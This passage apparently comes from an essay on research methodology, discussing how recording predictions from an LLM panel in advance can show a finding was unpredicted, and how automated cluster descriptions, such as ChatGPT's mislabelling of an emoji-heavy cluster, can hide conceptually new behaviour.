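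Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to call a finding obvious, or surprising, after the fact. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) does this for claims about the design of small neural networks. A panel of language models, told only what the benchmark is, gives each claim a probability from 0 to 100. Another model proposes hypotheses either from the same description or after seeing the results of 100 experiments. The study, which was preregistered, found that selecting among the hypotheses raised the proportion that were true above what the panel expected. A developer could collect predictions in the same way before comparing two versions of a chatbot. Asking its engineers for predictions too would help show which findings were new to the developer.

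These controls can show that a behaviour was unpredicted but not that it is conceptually new, because the describer may have given an unfamiliar pattern a familiar name. One of Miller and Alexander's clusters consisted largely of self-descriptions full of emojis. ChatGPT called it "Polarized Political Users", while the researchers, who read 40 to 50 of the texts, called it "Emojis". If a cluster keeps reappearing with different embeddings but no description lets a judge pick out its members, it may reflect a conceptually new behaviour. Some such clusters contain no real category, so a person would have to read the texts to find out.
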